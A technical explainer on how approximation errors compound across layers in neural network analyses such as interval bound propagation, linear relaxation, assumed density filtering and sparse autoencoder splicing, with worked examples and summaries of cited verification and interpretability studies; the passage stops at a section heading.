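# How approximation error compounds with depth in layer-by-layer analyses of neural networks

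## How an error travels from one layer to the next

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. Many methods for analysing a network go through the layers in the same order. They replace each layer's exact behaviour with a simpler approximation, because the exact behaviour takes too much computation or is too complicated to interpret, and use the approximate result as the input to the next layer. Each approximation introduces an error, which every later layer then transforms. The size of the error at the output determines how deep a network the method can handle.

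How error compounds with depth depends mostly on two quantities: the factor by which each layer amplifies or shrinks incoming error, and the extent to which errors from different layers point in the same direction.

### Networks and the residual stream

The simplest layered network is the multilayer perceptron. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of the resulting vector is the activation of one neuron. The width, n, is the number of neurons per layer, and the depth, L, is the number of layers.

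Language models use a different design, the transformer, in which each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the stream at any depth is the sum of the original word embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An error in the stream likewise reaches the output unchanged unless a later layer reacts to it. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025), Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues write the whole transformer as a chain of such additions. Each layer makes two, one from the attention block, which moves information between words, and one from a small perceptron, so GPT-3's 96 layers make 192 additions.

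### Four ways to approximate a layer

Bound propagation starts from a set of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given photograph, and computes for each neuron a range that is guaranteed to contain all its activations on those inputs. It approximates the set of possible activations with a simpler set that encloses it, such as a box. The error consists of the activations in the simpler set that none of the inputs can produce. The looseness of a range is its width divided by the width of the true range, so an exact range has a looseness of 1.

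Assumed density filtering works with a probability distribution over inputs instead of a set. After each layer, it replaces the true distribution of activations with the closest member of a simple family, nearly always a Gaussian. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) gives the common form of this rule, which chooses the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the true distribution. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, showed that their method for passing uncertainty through a network is assumed density filtering applied to the activations. The replacement introduces error because a Gaussian can't represent every feature of the true distribution. After a ReLU, for example, many activations are exactly zero, and a Gaussian can't reproduce the resulting spike.

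Moment propagation is the broader family of methods. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the basic version, which carries a mean and a covariance from layer to layer without running any inputs through the network. Wu and colleagues also track higher-order cumulants, which are zero for a Gaussian and so measure departure from one. A closure rule computes a layer's output statistics from the few input statistics that are tracked, and the error is what the untracked ones would have contributed. With a Gaussian closure, the method is the same as assumed density filtering. Exact propagation is infeasible in general. According to *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2025), accurate propagation through a deep network is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical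 formula.

The last method comes from interpretability research and approximates one activation vector at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an encoder that turns the vector x into a much longer, mostly zero list of coefficients, and a decoder that turns the coefficients back into a vector x̂ close to x. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used lists of 65,536 directions and allowed between 40 and 320 to be active at once. Splicing replaces x with x̂ and lets the model run on. The error is the difference x̂ − x.

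Splicing an SAE into a model changes the model's computation only through the difference between the original activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) spliced an SAE into the residual stream after each of a Gemma model's 26 layers, stored the difference at every layer and added it back, which restored the original outputs. The differences were sizable. On the prompts in that study, the share of variance the SAEs failed to explain ranged from 0.06 at the first layer to 0.53 at layer 22.

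### The recursion

Write $h_l$ for the exact vector that enters layer l, $\hat h_l$ for the vector that enters it in the approximate computation, and $e_l = \hat h_l - h_l$ for the carried error, the error that arrives from earlier layers. Let $f_l$ be the layer and $\hat f_l$ its approximation. Adding and subtracting $f_l(\hat h_l)$ splits the error after the layer into two parts:

$$e_{l+1} = \big[f_l(\hat h_l) - f_l(h_l)\big] + \big[\hat f_l(\hat h_l) - f_l(\hat h_l)\big].$$

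The first bracket is the real layer's response to a disturbed input. For a small disturbance it is close to $J_l e_l$, where $J_l$ is the layer's Jacobian: the matrix that records how much each output entry changes per unit of change in each input entry. The second bracket is new. For a small disturbance it is close to the local error $\delta_l$, the error that the approximation makes when its input is exact. Hence

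$$e_{l+1} \approx J_l\, e_l + \delta_l .$$

The same form applies to moment methods, where h is the list of tracked statistics instead of the activations, and to bound propagation, where h is the endpoints of the ranges. In a transformer, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the layer's own output with respect to its input. The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which passes existing errors on to the next layer.

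Researchers in several fields have derived this formula separately. *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives it for the error caused by replacing each smooth activation function with straight-line segments. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) derives a version for rounding errors, which arise because computers store numbers with few digits. This version uses relative errors, which a layer can enlarge. For example, if a neuron adds 100 and −99, and each term is off by 1% in the direction that raises the sum, the result is off by 1.99, which is 199% of the correct answer. The sum's relative error is 199 times that of each term. This ratio is the sum's condition number, and it is large when large terms nearly cancel.

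Applying the recursion again and again, from an exact input, turns it into a sum:

$$e_{L+1} \approx \delta_L + J_L\,\delta_{L-1} + J_L J_{L-1}\,\delta_{L-2} + \dots + J_L \cdots J_2\,\delta_1 .$$

Each layer adds its local error once, and that error is then multiplied by the Jacobians of all later layers. An early layer's error is therefore multiplied more times than a later layer's. Reducing the largest local error may do little to reduce the output error if later layers would have damped it.

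An experiment on a single step gives direct evidence for that last point. In *LAMP*, Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026) ran the language model GPT-2 XL with low-precision arithmetic inside its attention blocks and recomputed 0.9% of the products at full precision. When they chose the products whose errors the next operation would amplify most, arithmetic with 7 bits of precision came as close to the full-precision model as arithmetic with 10 bits throughout. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen products had no effect, and choosing the products most error-prone in themselves brought no gain either.

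The recursion is an approximation that depends on two conditions. The first is that the carried error is small enough for the Jacobian to predict the layer's response. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tested this in a language model by comparing 46 Jacobians with the following layer's actual response, and found a discrepancy of about 5% when the disturbance was less than a tenth the size of the vector used to build it. SAE errors are often larger than that. Because size scales with the square root of variance, an unexplained variance of 0.53 corresponds to an error about 73% as large as the activation's typical variation. The linear formula is at best a guide for errors of that size.

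The other condition is that the approximation behaves much the same on a disturbed input as on an exact one. Hu and colleagues include an extra term to account for cases where it doesn't. This condition matters for splicing because an SAE learns from clean activations, but in a chain of splices every SAE after the first receives activations that earlier ones have altered. Each of these later SAEs may also remove part of the error it receives or make it worse.

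### Thirty-two layers at one per cent

The Jacobian is a large matrix, and it treats different directions differently. Much of the behaviour survives, though, if a single number takes its place: the gain g, the factor by which a layer multiplies a small error in its input. With L layers, equal local errors ε of one sign and equal gains, the total is a geometric series,

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{L-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{g^L - 1}{g - 1},$$

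or simply Lε when g is exactly 1. Take 32 layers, each with a local error of 1%.

| Gain per layer | All errors of one sign | Independent signs (typical size) | Alternating signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 201% | 46% | 9.6% |
| 1.0 | 32% | 5.7% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 9.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

If all the layers' errors have the same sign, the total is 32% at a gain of 1, 201% at 1.1 and 9.7% at 0.9. At gain 1.1, the first layer's 1% error grows to about 19% by the end. At gain 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.04%, and nearly all of the final error comes from the last couple of dozen layers. The 201% figure means that the approximation has become useless. It isn't a literal estimate of the error, because the calculation assumes that errors are small compared with the signal.

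When the depth doubles to 64 layers, the total for errors of one sign exceeds 4,400% at gain 1.1 and doubles to 64% at gain 1. At gain 0.9 it barely changes, because the total can never exceed ε/(1 − g), which here is 10%.

These cases give the four answers that researchers have defended:

- **Errors multiply.** The gain exceeds 1, and the total grows exponentially with depth.
- **Errors add.** The gain is about 1 and the local errors point the same way, so the total grows in proportion to depth.
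- **Errors fade.** The gain is below 1, and the total levels off.
- **Errors cancel.** Local errors point against one another, and the total stays below what their sizes would suggest, in the extreme case at zero.

The first three cases differ in the gain, while cancellation depends on the directions of the errors, so it can occur with any of them. But it does not undo amplification. With alternating signs and a gain of 1.1, the total error grows from 9.6% after 32 layers to about 212% after 64.

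### Coherent and independent errors

Signs are a shorthand for directions. In a network with hundreds or thousands of neurons per layer, two errors can point the same way, point opposite ways or, most commonly if they have nothing to do with each other, stand nearly at right angles. Errors at right angles combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle do: their squares add. At gain 1, with L local errors of size ε and an average correlation ρ between pairs of them, the expected squared total is

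$$L\,\varepsilon^2 + L(L-1)\,\rho\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

The total squared error is L²ε² when the errors are coherent (ρ = 1) and Lε² when they are independent (ρ = 0), so it grows with the square of depth in the first case and in proportion to depth in the second. With 32 layers, coherent errors produce a squared error 32 times larger than independent ones, or an error about 5.7 times larger. At that depth, the errors cancel completely if every pair has a slight negative correlation of −1/31.

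The formula also shows that even a small correlation between layers' errors can greatly increase the total. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 doubles the typical total from 5.7% to 11.5%, because there are 992 ordered pairs of layers and only 32 layers. The same correlation has a larger effect in a deeper network, and with any fixed positive correlation, the mean squared total again grows with the square of depth once the network is deep enough.

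Rounding errors are the best-studied case. A running sum of n products behaves like a chain of n steps with gain 1, each of which adds a small local error. The classical worst-case bound grows as n, while a bound that treats the errors as independent and zero on average grows as √n. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the growth factors are 4,096 and 64. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) reports that √n matches observed errors far better. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) calls the independence assumption useful but not always realistic, and cites later work that needs only a weaker assumption. Engineers can also come close to meeting the assumption by using stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. El arar and colleagues point out that this keeps the errors from all going in the same direction.

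The approximations here have no comparable protection. A method that replaces every layer's distribution with a Gaussian makes the same kind of error at every layer, so some of those errors probably share a direction, though this needs to be checked by measurement.

### What counts as a large error

Even when the errors are known, how serious they seem depends on the measure. The three in common use are the increase in a language model's loss, the mean squared error and the worst-case range.

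The loss (cross-entropy) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word that really comes next. An error affects the loss only to the extent that it changes predictions, so a large error in a direction that later layers ignore has no effect. Poduval and colleagues found that the loss and the share of variance recovered favored different SAEs. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia, ordinary SAEs recovered 82% to 90% of the variance of the activations, and a modified kind, trained only on what an earlier layer could not predict, recovered 78% to 86%. But when every SAE received clean activations, the modified kind raised the loss less at every setting. At the most generous setting the loss was 2.398, against 2.260 for the untouched model, so the typical probability of the correct word fell by about 13%.

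Losses do not add up as errors do, either. In the same experiments, splicing ordinary SAEs into four layers at once raised the loss by much less than the sum of the rises from splicing in each one alone. Errors that partly cancel could explain the gap, but it can also arise without cancellation. If two SAEs discard the same component of the stream, the model loses it only once, and a model that already predicts badly after one splice has less room to get worse.

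Mean squared error is averaged over inputs or over many random networks, so it fully reflects any cancellation between errors. Wu and colleagues divide it by the variance of the network's output, which allows a direct comparison with sampling. Running N random inputs through the network and averaging the results gives a score of exactly 1/N. If the percentages in the 32-layer example are fractions of the output's standard deviation, an error of 32% matches the accuracy of about 10 samples, 9.7% about 107 and 5.7% about 312, while an error of 201% is worse than running a single input. A fairly accurate analysis may therefore not justify its compute if sampling can match it with less.

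A worst-case range has to hold for every input in the set, including one for which all the errors add in the same direction. For 32 independent errors of 1% at gain 1, it must allow for 32%, although the typical error is 5.7%. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) proves a bound of this type for perceptrons. For each layer an error still has to cross, the bound multiplies it by the steepest slope of the activation function, the number of neurons and the largest weight. The paper also proves that the bound is tight, meaning that some network, input and set of errors reaches it. In most networks the error is far smaller, partly because the worst direction for one layer is seldom the worst for the next. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a largest gain of 2, so multiplying the two gives an upper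 bound of 4, but together the layers leave every error at its original size.

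## The case that errors multiply: guaranteed bounds

Bound propagation gives the strongest grounds for thinking that errors multiply, because its guarantees must hold even when errors from different neurons don't cancel, however rare that is. In a randomly initialised network, the ranges it computes widen at each layer by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of neurons per layer.

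### Interval arithmetic, layer by layer

The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and nothing about how neurons vary together. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b, and each entry of x lies between known limits. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, give the usual rule, which splits W into its positive weights $W^+$ and its negative weights $W^-$:

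$$\underline z = W^+\underline x + W^-\overline x + b, \qquad \overline z = W^+\overline x + W^-\underline x + b.$$

A neuron's output before ReLU is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at their minimum and inputs with negative weights are at their maximum. The opposite choices give the upper limit. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output. For example, if a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 from two inputs between 0 and 1, its lower limit is 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and its upper limit is 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. After ReLU, the range is [0, 3].

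The affine rule is shorter when written using the radius r of a range, which is half its width. The new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the whole method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

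A very small example shows the weakness. Suppose x lies in [0, 1], two neurons each copy x, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but the interval rule returns [−1, 1] because it uses only the ranges of the two copies, which don't rule out one copy being 1 while the other is 0.

Each step produces the tightest possible box for the box it receives. But that box can include points that no permitted input produces, such as (1, 0) in the example, and the bounds for every later layer must cover those points too. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with only two layers. The classifier chooses class 1 on every permitted input, because the other class's score minus class 1's never exceeds −0.3. IBP's upper bound on that difference is 0.6, so it can't certify the result.

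The same paper isolates the cause in networks without ReLU. If each input can vary by ε, the true radii of the outputs are

$$|W_L \cdots W_2 W_1|\,\varepsilon, \quad\text{while IBP gives}\quad |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon.$$

The exact calculation multiplies the weight matrices first, which lets positive and negative terms cancel, and then takes absolute values. Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes absolute values at every layer, which prevents this cancellation.

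### How fast the ranges widen

Let the weights be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice for ReLU networks. The average size of such a weight, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) × √(2/n), or about 1.13/√n. A neuron's radius is a sum of n of these sizes, each multiplied by the radius r of an input. The affine step therefore turns r into about

$$n \times \frac{1.13}{\sqrt n} \times r = 1.13\,\sqrt n\; r,$$

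which is about 18r at width 256. ReLU turns [−r, r] into [0, r], which is half as wide. A range that lies wholly above zero keeps its full width and one wholly below zero shrinks to nothing, so the average is again a half. Together, the two steps multiply the radius by √(n/π), or about 9 at width 256.

A typical real disturbance stays about the same size from layer to layer. Suppose it changes each input by about d, with signs unrelated to the weights. The n terms in each sum then partly cancel, and their mean squares add, so the mean squared change is n × (2/n) × d² = 2d². ReLU blocks the change in the half of the neurons that are switched off, which brings the average back to d². The network's actual gain is therefore about 1, averaged over random weights, compared with 9 for interval arithmetic. The whole difference arises because interval arithmetic treats the n contributions to each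 neuron as if they all had the same sign.

The first layer adds no looseness, because its inputs actually fill a box. Each later layer of width 256 makes the ranges about 9 times looser, so they are about 400 million times too wide after ten layers and about 4 × 10²⁹ times too wide after 32.

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives the same gain and checks it on a seven-layer image network, averaging over 100 random draws of the weights. When the weights had variance 2/n, layers with n = 576 inputs per neuron widened the ranges 13.5 times, and a layer with n = 32,768 widened them 102 times. Both figures match √(n/π). A more common initialisation with smaller weights still widened the ranges 45 times at the largest layer.

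Mao and colleagues prove theorems about looseness itself, which they measure by its inverse, tightness. For two random layers without ReLU, tightness is about 1.25/√n. At width 500 that is 0.056, so the ranges are about 18 times too wide. With ReLU, tightness is √2 times higher in wide networks, so looseness is √(n/π), the factor derived above. For deeper networks without ReLU, Mao and colleagues prove that looseness grows at least exponentially, gaining at least one factor of the two-layer looseness for every two layers. The calculation above gives one factor for every layer after the first. For ten layers of width 500, the theorem therefore guarantees a looseness of at least about 1.8 million, while the estimate is closer to 10¹¹.

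Smaller initial weights don't make the bounds less loose, because Mao and colleagues prove that looseness does not depend on the variance of the weights. Shi and colleagues propose an initialisation that sets the interval gain to exactly 1, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) still uses it because it makes the starting ranges smaller. At width 256, however, this initialisation shrinks real disturbances about ninefold per layer, so the true ranges shrink rapidly with depth while the computed ranges only stop growing.

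Residual connections, such as those in a transformer, also widen the intervals. Each one adds a layer's input to its output, and the widths of the two intervals add even if the output would have cancelled part of the input. Shi and colleagues calculate that each addition doubles the width if the layer's own interval gain is 1. GPT-3's 192 additions would then widen the intervals by a factor of 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Halving the result of each addition removes this growth, but it also halves the signal.

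### Substituting back to the input

The error in the two-copies example disappears if the method stores each neuron as a formula in the input x, because the subtraction then gives x − x = 0. Linear relaxation applies this idea to whole networks by bounding each neuron from below and above with linear functions of the input instead of two numbers.

Affine layers need no approximation, because a linear function of linear functions is linear. ReLU does need one if its input z can be either negative or positive. For z between $\underline z$ and $\overline z$, the best upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound:

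$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{\overline z}{\overline z - \underline z}\,(z - \underline z).$$

To bound a neuron deep in the network, the method starts with that neuron's formula and replaces each variable with its upper or lower line, layer by layer, until only inputs remain, a process called back-substitution. It then finds the largest and smallest values of the resulting formula over the permitted inputs.

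For example, ReLU(z) − z has a true range of [0, 1] when z is in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] minus [−1, 1], which is [−1, 2]. Back-substitution with the upper line, 0.5z + 0.5, gives 0.5 − 0.5z, which never exceeds 1. The lower line, αz, gives (α − 1)z, whose smallest value is −1 if α = 0 and 0 if α = 1, so the lower limit is exact only when α = 1. The DeepPoly method sets α to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule that minimises the area between the two lines. CROWN works in much the same way, and its successor α-CROWN adjusts every α by gradient descent to tighten the final bound.

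α-CROWN takes more computation than IBP. In the version Le and colleagues describe, each layer needs its own back-substitution through all the layers before it, so a 32-layer network takes 528 steps per round of adjustment, compared with 32 for IBP. Each step also multiplies two matrices, whereas IBP multiplies a matrix by a vector.

Looseness can still build up, because the lines at each ReLU depend on the range of its input. For z in [−r, r], the upper line is r/2 above the ReLU at z = 0. A wide range early in the network therefore leads to looser lines at later layers, and those lines widen the ranges that follow.

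No choice of α can remove the limit that also comes from considering one neuron at a time. For a single ReLU, the triangle between the upper line, the zero line and the line z is the smallest convex shape that contains the curve. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, describe this triangle as a popular choice in verification. No method that considers each neuron separately can do better, but the triangle ignores what several neurons can do jointly.

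For x and y in [−1, 1], the true maximum of ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) is 2. The triangle relaxation gives 3, because at x = 1 and y = 0 each ReLU receives 1 and its triangle allows an output of 1.5. Plain intervals give 4. Tightening the bound from 3 to 2 requires relaxing both neurons jointly or splitting into cases.

Branch-and-bound gives exact answers by splitting each ReLU whose input may have either sign into two cases and solving them separately. In each case that ReLU is linear, so it needs no relaxation. With k such neurons there may be 2ᵏ cases, and De Palma and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance. They stop each verification attempt after 30 minutes.

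Dependencies between the inputs also matter. Le and colleagues verify a decoder that rebuilds images from radio signals. Fading rotates all the received symbols by the same unknown angle. Separate intervals would let each symbol rotate by a different angle, so the team added the rotation to the network as an extra first layer with two uncertain inputs. For their largest decoder, the median guaranteed error fell from 0.46 to 0.27. With 10 degrees of uncertainty, the new encoding certified 192 cases, compared with 19 for separate intervals.

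### Training the looseness away

The main reply to the exponential theorems is that looseness depends on the network as well as the method. The theorems assume random weights, but training can find weights that give tighter bounds. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers with a loss that included the worst scores IBP allowed, and slowly increased the permitted disturbance from zero. They measured verified error, the share of test images for which the verifier failed to prove the right answer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was 67.96% when every pixel could change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The best earlier result was 78.22%. More elaborate methods with tighter relaxations had done worse, so training had evidently adapted the networks to the loose bounds.

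Mao and colleagues measured the adaptation by comparing five training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, allowing every pixel in an image to change by up to 2 brightness steps. Adversarial training searches for harmful disturbances and trains on them, without computing any guarantee. COLT runs its search inside relaxed versions of the layers, one layer at a time. IBP-R, De Palma and colleagues' method, adds a light penalty on interval looseness to adversarial training. SABR propagates a small box inside the region of permitted changes, and IBP propagates the whole region. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier proved the network classifies correctly under every permitted change.

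| Training method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 81.2% | not reported | about 1,000 |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.7% | about 110 |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | about 30 |
| SABR | 75.6% | 57.7% | 5.5 |
| IBP | 63.0% | 51.3% | 1.2 |

IBP training made the intervals nearly exact, but accuracy was 18 percentage points lower than with adversarial training. When pixels could change by 8 steps, IBP training reduced looseness to about 1.02, and accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 69.3% for adversarial training. The looseness figures are for very small boxes. In a check on a small network, they were within 2.2% of the exact values for larger boxes.

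IBP-R has the best certified accuracy in the table, although its intervals are about 30 times too wide. Its certificates come from branch-and-bound, which can tolerate moderately loose bounds. In De Palma and colleagues' own runs, these networks had a verified accuracy of 61.97% and classified 66.39% of images correctly under attack. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are less than 5 percentage points apart.

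Requiring tight bounds reduces accuracy because it severely restricts the weights. For two layers with no ReLU between them, IBP is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. Mao and colleagues prove that in a square network of width n with no zero entries, only 2n − 1 of the n² signs linking inputs to outputs can then be chosen freely, or 511 of 65,536 at width 256. Training can also tighten the ranges by permanently switching neurons off, since a neuron that always outputs zero has a range of zero width. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training tends to do this, and they added a penalty to counter it.

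Depth still limits certification in networks trained with IBP. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train networks of 3 to 13 layers, again with changes of up to 2 brightness steps. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers and then fell. Widening the seven-layer network up to sixteenfold kept raising that share, though by less each time. So a network can learn weights that stop the ranges from exploding, but that restriction limits the network more as layers are added.

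### Thousands of steps without growth

Some networks avoid the growth by design. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, November 2026) studies recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a state carried from each word to the next. A text of 4,096 words therefore takes 4,096 steps, far more than the number of layers in any ordinary stack.

Their theory depends on how one step transforms the state. In Mamba and some related designs, each entry of the state is multiplied by its own non-negative number, and then a new term is added. Entries don't mix and signs don't flip, so there is nothing to cancel. In the matrix formula above, removing the minus signs before multiplying gives the same result as removing them after. The recurrence therefore adds no looseness beyond what comes from computing intervals for the multipliers and added terms.

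Other designs rotate the state, and a rotated box needs a larger upright box to contain it. In the study's two-dimensional example, every step shrinks the state by a factor of 0.85 while the box around it grows by a factor of 1.2. If each step also adds an input of size up to ε, the true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero, but the interval radius reaches about 22,700ε after 50 steps. Disks avoid this problem because a rotated disk is still a disk. Xie and Alanwar prove that for networks with fixed rotations, a disk's radius is never more than π/2 times too large, regardless of the number of steps.

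They tested the theory on small networks, with two layers of width 64, that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They placed up to 4,096 words of neutral licence text before each review and let every word's embedding vary within a tiny box. They measured looseness as the loss of certainty computed with IBP, divided by the loss predicted from the network's derivatives. They fixed the success criteria before the main runs.

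- **Non-negative multipliers.** In all ten networks, median looseness at 4,096 words was between 0.69 and 1.06 times its value at 256 words. The level was high throughout, from about 500 to 178,000, but certified training brought it down to about 2.
- **Rotating states, in boxes.** Median looseness was already about 5 × 10⁶⁵ with no added text. From 1,024 words on, the numbers overflowed on almost every review.
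- **Rotating states, in disks.** The same networks on the same reviews had a looseness between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length, including the infinite limit.

For the older LSTM and GRU designs, in which the state helps to control its own update, the team disturbed a single word and measured the largest disturbance for which IBP could still prove the prediction. Sixteen words back from the end, that limit was at most about a ten-thousandth of its value for the last word. From 128 words back, IBP certified nothing. On a typical review, the actual network damped disturbances, while its interval version amplified them by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word.

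Linear relaxation delayed the collapse. On the LSTM and GRU networks, CROWN still certified at least a tenth of the original disturbance at a distance of 64 words on every review tested, but a single bound took nearly three minutes. Zonotopes, shapes that record some of the dependencies between state entries, reached 128 words on the GRU and 512 on the LSTM for most reviews. They reached further when they stored more dependencies.

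These results count against any general law that interval errors multiply with depth. On networks of the same size, the same method's looseness stays flat in one case and overflows in another, depending on whether the method's shapes suit the network's operations. However, the flat cases are a narrow class. Their chain runs through time, and state entries don't mix from one word to the next, whereas the theorems about random weights concern layers that mix every neuron with every other. Xie and Alanwar also point out that no theorem predicts the flat looseness of the full two-layer networks.

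### Skipped neurons

Exponential theorems also exist for methods that offer no guarantees. Ebrahimi, Advani and Asudeh (2023), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Sampling-Based Techniques for Training Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied a way to speed up training by computing only the neurons likely to have large activations and treating the rest as zero. A hashing scheme picks the neurons, sometimes as few as 5% of a layer. Suppose that in every sum the terms kept are c times the terms dropped, and that the activation function is linear. Then each layer's exact value exceeds its estimate by a further factor of (c + 1)/c, and after k layers the error as a share of the estimate is

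$$\left(\frac{c+1}{c}\right)^{k} - 1.$$

For c = 5, the error is 20% after one layer, 107% after four and 198% after six.

The theorem depends on the strong assumption that c is fixed and positive. The dropped terms then always have the same sign as the kept ones, so every local error is in the same direction. If the sign alternated from layer to layer, the factors would be 1.2 and 0.8, and the error after six layers would be about 12%. Measuring the error relative to the estimate also makes the growth look worse. After six layers the estimate is about a third of the true value, so the error relative to the true value is 67%, and it can never exceed 100%.

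Experiments still showed accuracy falling sharply with depth. On handwritten digits, it fell from 70% with five hidden layers to 25% with seven. A different sampling method scored 97% with ten layers and 96% with twenty, but it computes the forward pass exactly and approximates only the backward pass, which calculates the weight updates. The comparison therefore supports the claim that approximating the forward pass causes the decline. It doesn't establish the exponential rate, because the network whose accuracy fell was also trained using its approximations, which may have affected how well it learned.

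### Proofs built on explanations

If bounds are loose because they ignore how a network works, explaining how it works should help tighten them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention layer and no perceptron. The team trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and worked out that the models find the largest number by attending much more to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to.

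The researchers then wrote programs that prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. One program runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A second uses the model's division into separate paths to guarantee an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer. Proofs that rely more heavily on the explanation need about 2²¹ operations, and the best of them guarantees at least 70.2%.

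The shortfall comes from whatever the explanation leaves out. In the matrix that determines attention, the team understood the dominant component, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise, but a proof still has to account for it. Checking exactly how it combines with noise elsewhere in the model would make the proof long again, so a short proof has to assume the worst combination. Gross and colleagues report that the assumed noise can grow quickly from one part of the model to the next, even when the actual noise is small, until the guarantee is worthless.

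The direct path, which carries the input around the attention layer, contributes almost nothing to the model's performance. Yet in one extreme case, when a proof replaced that path's matrix with a simpler one and bounded the remainder using only its singular values, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 57 correct sequences out of 16.8 million. A more careful treatment with about the same amount of computation guaranteed 63% accuracy.

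All of this happened within a single layer, where the noise passes through only a few matrices. In a deep model, the noise would have many more places to combine. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later compact proofs gave useful guarantees for transformers trained on modular addition and other group operations, and the bounds were tighter where the explanation was more detailed. People still write these proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to extending them to larger models.

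### The largest certified models

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified what was then the largest network with a useful guarantee, a ten-layer residual network that sorted images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels into 1,000 classes. When pixels could change by one brightness step, its verified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. Le and colleagues say current verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters. The deepest of the IBP-trained networks described above had 13 layers.

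Language models are much harder to certify. *BlockCert* (2025) notes that verification tools often fail to scale to modern ones, and it certifies one transformer block at a time. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks claims about particular circuits and states that it does not aim to verify whole language models. The largest language model with anything close to a certificate is probably GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds how GPT-2's attention mechanisms respond to small changes in the input. One term in the bound is estimated from samples and doubled for safety, so the result is weaker than a proof. The researchers searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of inputs and disturbance sizes, on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, and found none. They have not yet certified circuits in which several attention heads feed into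 one another.

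## The case that errors only add, or fade: assumed density filtering

Interval bounds widen quickly because they have to cover every permitted input, including one for which all the errors reinforce each other. Assumed density filtering describes typical inputs instead. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, proved that if every step of a process is random enough, its old errors fade and the expected total error stays below a fixed limit, however many steps the process takes. An ordinary neural network has no such randomness, so a similar argument shows at most that errors add, and even that guarantee is nearly vacuous for ReLU layers.

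### From tracking to neural networks

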